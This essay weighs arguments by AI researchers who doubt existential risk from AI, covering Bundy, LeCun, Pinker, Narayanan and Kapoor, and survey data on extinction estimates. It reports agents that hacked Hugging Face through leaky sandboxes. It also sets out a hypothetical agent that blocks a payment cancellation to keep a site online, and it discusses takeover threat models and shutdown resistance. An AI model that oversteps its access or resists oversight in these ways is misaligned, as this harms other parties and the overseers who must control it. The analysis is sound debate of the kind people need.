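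He had also heard the promises before. In the early 1970s the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report so critical of AI that the British authorities cut its funding, and Bundy's department shrank from six permanent staff to four. The department grew in the 1980s with government money, but then AI again fell short of expectations. Bundy told Archives of IT that two of the field's pioneers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had published a list of goals they expected AI to reach within ten years. AI eventually reached some of them, he added, but took about ten times as long. This weakens the argument from hype, because it is evidence that AI researchers get their dates wrong rather than that their predictions never come true.

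Bundy thought AGI was possible. He believed science could in principle explain everything in human cognition, and that anyone who understood it would surely be able to emulate it, but he wrote, "I am not holding my breath."

### The machines he did worry about

Bundy worried that people credit narrow systems with too much intelligence. The intelligent beings people know are humans and other animals, which can cope with a wide range of situations. Someone who plays Go at world level can also cross a road and notice a kitchen fire. A machine that plays Go at that level isn't clever in other ways, but people naturally assume it is and may use it for work it cannot do.

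Bundy told Archives of IT that a medical program built for heart disease would diagnose a patient's cancer as a peculiar kind of heart disease. He also said that the American army had wanted software to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones. The program did well in tests, but then somebody noticed that it was relying on the quality of the photographs. The pictures of American tanks were sharp close-ups, while those of Russian tanks were taken from a long way off. The story has circulated in several versions for decades and may be a legend, but systems do make this kind of mistake, and a test will not reveal it if the test pictures share the same flaw.

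The technology site Motherboard overstated Bundy's case when it summed up his article by telling readers that crappy AI was more likely than super-AI to be our downfall. He thought dumb machines threatened individual people but not humanity, unless someone was stupid enough to let one launch weapons of mass destruction.

He thought governments had come close to this. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Satellites would detect Soviet missiles at launch, and X-ray lasers would destroy them before they got into orbit. The system would have only seconds to act, so no person could check its decision. Teller's laser would draw its power from a nuclear explosion, so firing it on a false alarm would still set off a bomb in space.

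Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the system would most likely mistake something harmless for an attack and start the war it was supposed to prevent. Earlier warning systems had raised the alarm over a moonrise and a flock of geese, but people were there to stop any retaliation and so prevented disaster. A group from Edinburgh met British Ministry of Defence scientists working on the project, who admitted that they had reached the same conclusion. According to Bundy, the project then quietly turned into something saner. He credited the computer scientists with winning the argument, though the end of the Cold War and technical trouble with the lasers must have helped.

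The story supports Bundy's claim that a machine need not be clever to be dangerous. A nuclear war might not kill everyone, but it would come close enough that the difference between a threat to humans and a threat to humanity would seem minor.

It also suggests a difficulty for Bundy, because the danger came from the authority that people were about to give the machine, and people give more authority to machines that work well. A general would not give control of the missiles to a program that kept losing war games, but he might give it to one that had beaten his staff in every exercise for ten years.

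Bundy saw a similar problem in the flash crash of May 2010, when fast, secret trading programs made American share prices plunge within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon, but a nuclear strike can't be reversed.

### What he wanted instead

Bundy proposed that AI systems should contain a model of their own scope and limits. The heart program would then detect that the cancer patient was outside its competence and warn the doctor to get help. He wanted designers to have a duty to build in such warnings. He also wanted systems to explain their reasoning in a way users could understand and agree with, and software engineers to find ways to verify programs with open-ended behaviour. He added that AI systems were increasingly improving themselves, so the warnings, explanations and checks would have to keep pace.

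People who fear misaligned AI also want most of what is proposed here. But the proposals work best against mistakes that involve no deception, such as those of a program that knows nothing about cancer. A program with an aim of its own could completely satisfy its users with an explanation that had little to do with why it acted. Verification could help in both cases, but only if someone can state precisely what the system should do. That is feasible for a railway signal but extremely hard for an assistant that should act in its users' interests.

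Bundy's view of jobs also depended on AI staying narrow. He expected a coalition of systems, each automating one small task. People would run the coalition, notice when a system could not handle a case, and deal with that case themselves. They would get much more done, services would become cheaper, and people might therefore want more of them. He thought it was an open question whether everyone would have satisfying work and a living income, and he saw this as more a political and social problem than a technical one. His own secondary school had been preparing him to operate a lathe, a job that he said automation has since abolished.

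He thought the patchiness would last even after scientists understood human thought, and he borrowed an analogy from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. People now understand how birds fly and could build ever more accurate artificial birds, but the cost would be exorbitant, and aeroplanes, helicopters and paragliders already meet their flying needs. Similarly, Bundy expected "a zoo of highly diverse AI machines", each as intelligent as its task required. He thought the areas where they were dumb would shrink but never disappear.

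Although the analogy is a good reason to doubt that engineers will copy the human mind, it gives little reason to think that their machines will be weaker than people. An airliner is a poor imitation of a swallow, but it flies faster and higher and carries several hundred passengers. The argument about cost could also support the opposite conclusion, because it may be cheaper to train one general system for ten thousand jobs than to build ten thousand specialised ones, just as one computer has replaced the typewriter, the calculator and the filing cabinet. Since 2017, AI systems have become much more general than Bundy led his readers to expect.

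### The replies, and what he has said since

Martin Smith, whose letter also answered a companion piece by Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, used Bundy's own concession against him. Smith wrote that somebody will discover the architecture of human intelligence unless something about it is permanently beyond the reach of science. The computing power, sensors, robots and algorithms that already exist will then be ready to use immediately, so a long period without general intelligence could end abruptly.

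Neither Smith nor Bundy showed whether one breakthrough was missing or twenty. Bundy had argued that progress depends on new concepts, but these are among the hardest things in science to forecast, so his argument is a weak reason to be confident that there is plenty of time.

In her exchange with Bundy, Myriam Abramson criticized his choice of examples. She pointed out that machines had reached roughly human performance in some tests of vision and speech recognition, and that DeepMind had built a game-playing program that both sees the board and moves the pieces. She also imagined general intelligence emerging across communication networks and tens of millions of connected devices. That part of her letter is weak, because connecting many devices doesn't make them intelligent.

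Her logical point is much better. Four applications that their designers made narrow on purpose cannot show that smart machines are harmless. Bundy answered that AI systems are narrow partly by design, but also because nobody had yet achieved AGI, which still looked distant. He had picked the four because people cite them most often as signs of progress. This is a reasonable reply about how soon AGI will arrive, but it doesn't address her complaint about danger.

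Bundy gave a shorter version of his case on Metafact, a website that puts questions to experts. MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* reproduces his answer, which begins "The short answer is no" and repeats that the threat comes from machines that are too dumb. MacDonald counts ten AI specialists who answered the question. Six chose "unlikely", two "extremely unlikely", one "likely" and one "near certain".

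Bundy was among the six who chose "unlikely", a milder claim than his opening sentence. "Unlikely" also fairly describes a 10% chance, so Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at about that level, could have chosen it too.

In the February 2020 interview, Bundy called worry about the singularity "mostly a lot of nonsense", named Elon Musk as someone who exaggerates what AI can do, and said it was unrealistic to expect very general intelligences. He predicted some disillusionment when people discovered how easily the new systems could be fooled. But he did not expect another collapse like the one after Lighthill's report, because machine learning now had real successes in medicine, speech recognition and other fields.

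Three years later Bundy, Chater and Muggleton (2023), in *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’*, presented the papers from a Royal Society meeting on AI and the study of the mind. They listed four public concerns about AI, which they took from parliamentary reports and a Royal Society report on machine learning:

- decisions that people can't see into
- accountability and its legal implications
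- the safety of automated systems that control things
- the threat to jobs

Existential risk is not on the list. The omission is weak evidence of what Bundy and colleagues thought about it, because they were summarising other bodies' reports in a preface to a collection of scientific papers. They also finished it in April 2023, several weeks before the Statement on AI Risk appeared. The preface acknowledges that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could do many open-ended language tasks at close to human level on some measures, which makes them far more general than a machine that can only play Go.

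Bundy does not seem to have published anything on existential risk since then. An online bibliography, *Alan Bundy*, lists his papers up to 2025, and none of the recent titles mentions risk to humanity. Several of the papers are about language models, including one from 2024 that tests OpenAI's models on qualitative reasoning and the latest, *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025). His view may be the same as in 2017, or testing these models may have changed it, so the article is not reliable evidence of what he thinks of AI in 2026.

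### Not soon, or not dangerous?

The title of Bundy's article is a claim that smart machines are not a threat, but he spends most of the article arguing for a different claim, that they are not coming soon.

| What Bundy argued | What follows if he was right |
|---|---|
| Faster chips do not supply new algorithms or concepts | Moore's Law cannot give a date for the singularity |
| Intelligence has many dimensions | AI will not overtake people at everything at one moment |
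| The famous successes were narrow, and a Big Switch would not make them general | Nobody had built AGI by 2017 |
| Common sense was unsolved, and earlier booms had disappointed | AGI was probably not near |
| Specialised machines are a cheaper way to get each job done | People may never bother to build a general one |
| Dumb machines already cause harm | They deserve attention now |

Bundy called the threat from superhuman intelligence very remote, but he never said such intelligence would be harmless if it arrived. Nothing in the table concerns how a general machine would behave if someone built it, and he did not argue that it would have good goals or that people could switch it off. His prediction of a zoo of specialists comes closest to a claim about safety, because machines with no general abilities would have trouble taking over. But that prediction is about what people will choose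 to build.

In 2017, then, Bundy was like a sceptic who doubts only the first premise of Joseph Carlsmith's calculation. A few years of fast progress could raise such a sceptic's estimate of the risk to the level that alarms other people, and Bundy offered no second argument for a low estimate.

The remoteness of superintelligence also doesn't settle what researchers should work on. Bundy thought concern about it was obscuring the real threat from dumb machines, but whether it was depends partly on where attention and money go. He cited a 2015 article by the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz as playing down the fears of Stephen Hawking and others, but they did not draw his conclusion. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* reports that they wanted researchers to concentrate even harder on near-term problems, but also to keep investigating the possible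 loss of control of machine intelligence, even if they judged the risk to be very small and far off.

Although intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could still be more intelligent than a person. Suppose a person scores 6 out of 10 for science, 7 for persuasion and 5 for planning. A machine that scores 10, 2 and 0 is neither more nor less intelligent than she is, and Bundy was right that it makes no sense to ask which of them is ahead. But a machine that scores 8, 9 and 7 is ahead of her however anyone weighs the three abilities. Because intelligence has many dimensions, some minds can't be ranked against each other, but that doesn't make the idea of superintelligence confused.

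The more dimensions there are, the harder it is to be ahead on all of them. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of surpassing people at each of twenty abilities, and the chances are independent. It then has only a 12% chance of surpassing them at all twenty (0.9^20). This is probably the best use a sceptic can make of Bundy's point, but the chances may not be independent. If a single advance in training improves all the abilities together, the chance of surpassing people at all twenty could be nearly 90%.

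A machine also does not have to surpass people at everything. It could take power without being able to ride a bicycle, enjoy a joke or tell a sheep from a field. If only five of the twenty abilities matter, the same calculation gives 59%. An intelligence explosion might require the machine to be superhuman only at designing AI systems. Bundy expected AI to be superintelligent in some narrow areas, and he gave no reason why AI research could not be one of them.

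He could answer that every plan depends on common sense, which makes it more than one ability among twenty. A machine might be superb at hacking and have an otherwise flawless plan for shutting down a country's electricity, but fail because it had not realised that an engineer could drive to the substation and turn the power back on by hand. Machines that made such mistakes would not achieve very much, whatever their other abilities. But this defence works only until someone builds a machine with common sense, which Bundy thought was possible.

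## Other grounds on which AI researchers reject the risk

Alan Bundy doubted that anyone would build a general machine soon. A sceptic could expect such machines within a few years and still think a catastrophe unlikely, because the argument for catastrophe has five steps and needs all of them. Researchers who reject it mostly rely on one or more of four claims:

- Today's methods will not produce general intelligence.
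- Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.
- AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, as earlier technologies did.
- The catastrophe is too vague, or the evidence for it too poor, to guide anyone's actions.

Yann LeCun has defended versions of the first three claims, so one person can hold several. But evidence that refutes one claim may not refute the others, and some sceptics disagree with each other.

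### Today's methods will not get there

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks most of the industry is building the wrong kind of machine. A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes them in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). On this view, a toddler who pushes cups off a table learns something about falling that can't be learned from text.

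LeCun held the same view in 2026. In January he warned that the industry was heading for a dead end, according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the Paris technology fair VivaTech he described people who expect bigger language models to become superintelligent as "LLM pilled". In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said the models were still not very good at reasoning and would not lead to human-level AI "for quite a while". He also advised readers to ignore the heads of AI companies because they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. LeCun has a vested interest too, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models and will do better if they disappoint.

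However, the Korean site iNews24 reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions. In 2026 AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so a system that does not know how to load a dishwasher might still be very good at designing its successor.

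Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, reached a similar conclusion from experiments on language models. As the models grew larger, they seemed to acquire "emergent abilities" that nobody had trained them for, and some people feared that independent planning might appear next, without warning. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025), Tayyar Madabushi attributes these abilities to in-context learning, in which a model completes a task by following examples in its prompt. For instance, a model given three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" can mark a fourth. He argues that in-context learning, together with memory and fluency, explains both what the models can do and where they fail. They need clear instructions for all but the simplest tasks, so he sees no sign that they could start projects of their own.

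His theory may well explain the models he studied, but the need for instructions is a weak safeguard. "Make this company as profitable as you can" is an instruction, and an agent that carries it out has to choose hundreds of steps that nobody specified. Following examples also does not easily explain a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859.

Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, whose article appeared beside Bundy's in 2017, made an earlier version of the case, arguing that success at particular tasks gave no good reason to expect a superintelligence. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that nobody knows how to build such a machine, or even whether it is possible, and that many key innovations are missing. Companies hope their models will supply those innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport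 calls this a warmed-over idea from the 1960s. I. J. Good did propose it then, but its age doesn't make it wrong.

These researchers deny the first step of the argument, that somebody will build very capable systems that pursue goals, but most deny it only for language models. Somebody may still find another method that works, and LeCun is trying to. Tayyar Madabushi accepts that a completely different technology might be dangerous, but he sees no indication that such a technology is likely.

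The term "language model" has also broadened. Mitchell explains that developers go on to train their systems on conversation, computer code, hard mathematics and human judgements of their answers, so ChatGPT and its rivals "are not simply language models". LeCun and Browning could therefore be right about systems trained on language alone, but their argument might have little bearing on the systems companies now sell.

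### Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and adds that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People are intelligent and also want to beat their rivals, but only because natural selection, which is a competition, produced both traits in the same animal. An engineer can build an intelligent machine without giving it the desire to beat rivals.

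Scott Fahlman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise argues that designers would have no reason to build drives for survival and status into AI. LeCun called the idea of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" at a 2023 press event (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Jerry Kaplan, a veteran of the AI industry, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2017) that people ask what the robots will think of "us" when there is no "they". He blamed this on Hollywood and on AI researchers who give their demonstrations humanlike voices and faces.

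The evolutionary argument is a good answer to films in which a computer wakes up and wants to rule, but it does little to rebut the fourth step of the case for catastrophe, that almost any goal gives a reason to gain power. Nick Bostrom, who also separates intelligence from goals, would accept most of the argument. He expects a machine to seek power because power is useful, even if it has no desire for power itself. Suppose a firm gives an agent the job of keeping its website online, and somebody in accounts is about to cancel the card that pays for the server. An agent that plans well will see that this would take the site down, and it may try to stop the cancellation even though nobody made it value money. Training might also give a machine an ambition that its designers didn't plan.

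Pinker also rejects the fear that a machine would pursue an innocent goal ruthlessly. In one of his examples, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He calls such stories self-refuting. He says they assume that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also assume that the machine could work out how to rewire people's brains yet misunderstand what they had asked for. In his view, interpreting a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them.

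Pinker's claim that intelligence would make a machine do what people meant is hard to reconcile with his first argument, that intelligence leaves a machine's goals open. The first argument implies that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too.

He is more convincing about the people. Engineers do test things, and he points out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks as societies learned from their mistakes. He also rejects the argument's fifth step, that a hostile AI would succeed, because he thinks it would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people helped it. But companies now sell products that provide much of that help. They connect AI agents to email, code and payment systems because an assistant without access to other systems isn't much use.

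LeCun says that AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if people realise a system is unsafe, "you just don't build it". Pinker gives the same advice about a doomsday computer. The advice is sound if people can recognise the dangerous machine in advance and every company that could build it holds back. Jacob Coxon resigned partly because he did not believe the companies would hold back.

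In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. In October Kaplan also still thought that those predicting doom were wrong, as he explained to Lehmann (2026) in the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

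If LeCun is right about what happened, there was no malice, and better engineering would have prevented it. But an agent that breaks into another company's computers because that helps with its assigned task is a small example of what Bostrom predicted. Kaplan wrote in 2017 that if HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills its crewmates to avoid being switched off, its designers failed to prioritise its goals properly. Most people who work on alignment would agree, and they are worried because they don't know how to do that. Researchers have begun to test whether current systems resist control, and those experiments are better evidence than analogies with apes or films.

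Pinker was still arguing about this in late 2026. In September the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and set out his reasons for doubt in writing instead. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) appeared under a line to the effect that the dangers of AI are real but doomerism might be counterproductive. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable". In November Pinker returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He also discussed whether intelligence brings a desire for power, and where the estimates of extinction come from, on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). His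 tone is a little more accommodating than in 2019, when he called the fears of takeover chimerical, but he is defending the same position.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" because they consider electricity and the internet normal too. They describe it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species and regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

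They expect the largest effects to take decades, because an advance has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and other organisations decide whether to adopt them and learn to use them. Even if a laboratory improved a model's diagnoses in a month, a hospital would still have to test the product on its own patients, satisfy regulators, work out who is liable for mistakes and persuade its doctors to change their routines.

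Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what it is in a position to bring about. A brilliant trading program that is only allowed to suggest trades has less power than a mediocre one with access to the bank's money. Their essay charts two routes from greater capability to loss of control, and dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, considers this chart central to the disagreement. People who fear superintelligence expect power to follow more or less automatically from capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions decide how much power a system gets, so safety depends on those decisions as well as on the model. Velikov, in *AI as Normal Technology*, lists controls they have in mind, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for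 its job.

So they mainly deny the fifth step, that a capable system would succeed in taking power. The most direct reply is that a system can use its capability to get power. A system that is good enough at hacking does not need anyone to grant it access, and one that gives good enough advice will probably be given access. Least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access it needs, works well as long as somebody can afford to insist on it, but competition can make it expensive. A bank whose program waits for human approval may lose money to one whose program doesn't.

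Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also compatible with a substantial risk. They say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so somebody could agree that AI will most likely be normal and still give Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10% for the possibility that it won't.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. He thought AI's new and unpredictable abilities could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping a company from releasing a model. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow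 process of organizational adoption". The same must be true of an AI system working against its owners, though they did not draw that conclusion.

To deal with misuse, they prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the basic techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish. A cheaper training method could then undo all of this, leaving a society that had relied on scarcity unprepared. Narayanan made the same point in slides for policymakers,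 warning that nonproliferation makes shocks much more sudden.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software security. For years, free tools have found flaws in programs on a scale that no human expert could match. Attackers could use these tools, but so could defenders, who had better access to the software and gained more. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended today. They want governments to pay for testing those systems and to tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders, to stop would-be bioterrorists whether or not AI helped them. They also admit that the American government is not very good at this kind of patient coordination.

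Most of these measures would be worth having whatever one thinks of the risk, since a well-defended power grid would also be harder for a hostile AI to attack. But resilience includes recovery, which requires survivors, and the disasters in their examples, from computer worms to dynamite, left plenty of them. Their case against restricting AI is much weaker for a disaster that would leave few or no survivors.

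In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. In a September post, he pointed out that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code but have become only moderately faster, because people still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify. He welcomed this bottleneck because it gives people a chance to notice what is going wrong.

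He added that human control could break down with fully autonomous self-improvement, which would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He does not present this as a change of mind, but in 2025 he and Kapoor simply rejected scenarios of very rapid take-off. His position is now closer to that of the people warning about self-improvement than the word "normal" suggests, though he still thinks that limits outside the laboratory would keep self-improvement from leading quickly to superintelligence.

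### Too vague to act on

Some sceptics object that the argument for the risk is too loose, or its evidence too thin, to justify any particular action, rather than singling out a false step. A week after the Statement on AI Risk appeared in 2023, Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning laboratory, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge also finds the scenarios too vague.

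Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, was blunter in October 2026. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he summarises Hinton as arguing that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce that learning in silicon, and can make as many copies as they like, which can then pool what they learn until they become superintelligent. Jordan says that none of these steps is credible, but he doesn't explain what is wrong with each one, and companies already run thousands of copies of a single model. He is more persuasive on engineering practice. He says chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get.

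In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, tells viewers alarmed by Coxon that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. He thinks many other risks are real and that some of what Coxon said is true. His objection is to the date, so someone who fears a catastrophe in 2045 could agree with him.

Mitchell gives the most careful account of why the evidence is poor, though her 2026 essay does not argue about extinction directly. She describes AI's abilities as jagged, meaning that AI is superb at some problems and surprisingly bad at others that look similar, and she distrusts the tests researchers use to measure them. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are a bit small. The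 answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Every model they tested did substantially worse with such details added.

High scores can mislead in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in that data. A program for spotting skin cancer had partly learned to detect rulers, because doctors tend to photograph dangerous growths next to them. Mitchell also recalls that in 2016 Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply.

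She is right that a test score poorly predicts what a system will do at work, although several of her examples involve models that are old by the field's standards. But the tests' weakness isn't especially reassuring, because it also means they can't rule out that a system is capable enough to be dangerous. A regulator who took her seriously would want better tests before the next release, as many worried researchers do.

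Mitchell also criticises the habit of picturing AI as an individual mind. She reports that some scholars see a language model as more like a library or a market, a technology for using what other people know. The choice of metaphor affects policy. People who think of AI as a tool will regulate it like a medical device, whereas people who imagine an agent that might go rogue will want to limit computing power. The library comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions better than it suits an agent, which can take actions such as breaking into another company's computers.

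Sceptics can also demand too much detail. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to say how, and any detailed story of her defeat would probably be wrong. But she can look up thousands of games that such programs have won. Nobody has seen a superintelligence in conflict with humanity, so the sceptics can reasonably ask for more than an analogy. Joseph Carlsmith's premise-by-premise calculation partly meets that request.

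The same vagueness affects the word "no". In October 2025 the news site The Conversation asked five researchers in Australia whether AI poses an existential risk, and Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, split three to two against. The three who said no gave different reasons:

- **Aaron Snoswell** thinks current systems match patterns without reasoning, and that all the risks come from human choices about how to build and use them.
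- **Sarah Vivienne Bentley** says that people write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat is "human, not machine".
- **Simon Coghlan** sees little evidence that a devastating superintelligence is coming soon, though he can't rule out a breakthrough. He worries that talk of one distracts from present harms.

Only Coghlan's answer is chiefly about whether a superintelligence is near. Bentley even accepts that AI might be an existential threat in the sense that it is transforming our lives. Her answer is close to Seyedali Mirjalili's, although he said yes. He is more worried that people will use AI to destroy civilisation, through militarisation and surveillance, than that AI will do it alone. Both think the danger comes from people, but only he counts that as a yes. Niusha Shafiabady, who also said yes, fears misuse too, but thinks that more capable AI could erode human control. The three-to-two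 split therefore doesn't show who disagrees with whom, and with five hand-picked people it would mean little anyway.

### Where the sceptics contradict each other

LeCun said in 2023 that there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. Pinker thinks it is nonsensical to ask when an AI will exceed human-level intelligence, because intelligence is a collection of separate skills. Kaplan saw very little evidence that machines would ever have minds. If LeCun is right, Pinker and Kaplan lose one of their reasons for calm, and safety depends on whether engineers can get machines smarter than themselves to behave. LeCun is confident that they can, but someone who accepted his forecast without sharing that confidence would have good reason to be frightened.

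The sceptics also disagree about AI self-improvement. Newport dismisses it as a rhetorical crutch, while Narayanan thinks a fully automated version could break human control and might be worth regulating. LeCun opposes slowing AI down at all. In Seoul he said that AI will progress gradually in many areas, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and rule people. He also said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. A government that consulted only sceptics would therefore still have to choose between quite different policies.

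The philosopher Dan Williams replies to many of them at once. He sympathises with what he calls responsible scepticism, and names Pinker and Narayanan as examples. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower, patchier and less dramatic than people alarmed about AI expect. In his view, AI will still be heading in the direction they describe, towards systems that do more of the work of improving AI and eventually transform the world. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is reassured only because they expect change to be slow. It does not answer Pinker's point about motives, because AI might never seek power, however long it has to develop.

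## What surveys of AI researchers show

The opinions of five researchers picked by a news site cannot show how common a view is in the field, and neither can an open letter. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People who run surveys at least know how many people they asked, unlike those who collect signatures.

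Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about the dangers of AI. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they asked very different questions. In one survey, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. In another, only about 3% mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most.

### Three rounds of the same survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led the best-known series of surveys. Her team writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks nearly the same questions each time. In 2016 and 2022 they invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues believe that the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was the largest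 survey of AI researchers up to then.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance that the outcome is extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has an even chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

High-level machine intelligence here means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace asked respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build it, and to divide a probability of 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.

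Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the expected date moved thirteen years earlier. But the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

In 2022 and 2023 the team also asked directly how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". They wrote three versions of this question and gave each respondent one of them at random. These were the answers in 2023:

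| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming somebody builds high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Advances in AI cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19% |

The question about losing control also had the largest share of people giving at least 10%, which was 51%.

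These answers are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, since people might also use it to kill everyone on purpose. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, but its median estimate was twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version of the question. But the groups were random and fairly large, so chance is a poor explanation. People probably find a danger easier to believe in when the question mentions how it would happen.

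The question about extremely bad outcomes has the lowest mean, even though respondents had to assume that somebody builds the machines, which should have raised their estimates. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have reminded them how many other things could happen.

Wording mattered even more for dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task*, the forecast was an even chance by 2047, but when they asked about every *occupation*, it was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. People asked to name a year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for a given year expected it in 34.

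So the 5% figure is good evidence against the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI takes extinction seriously, but it is too rough to show whether the typical researcher's real estimate is 2% or 8%.

### A median is not a consensus

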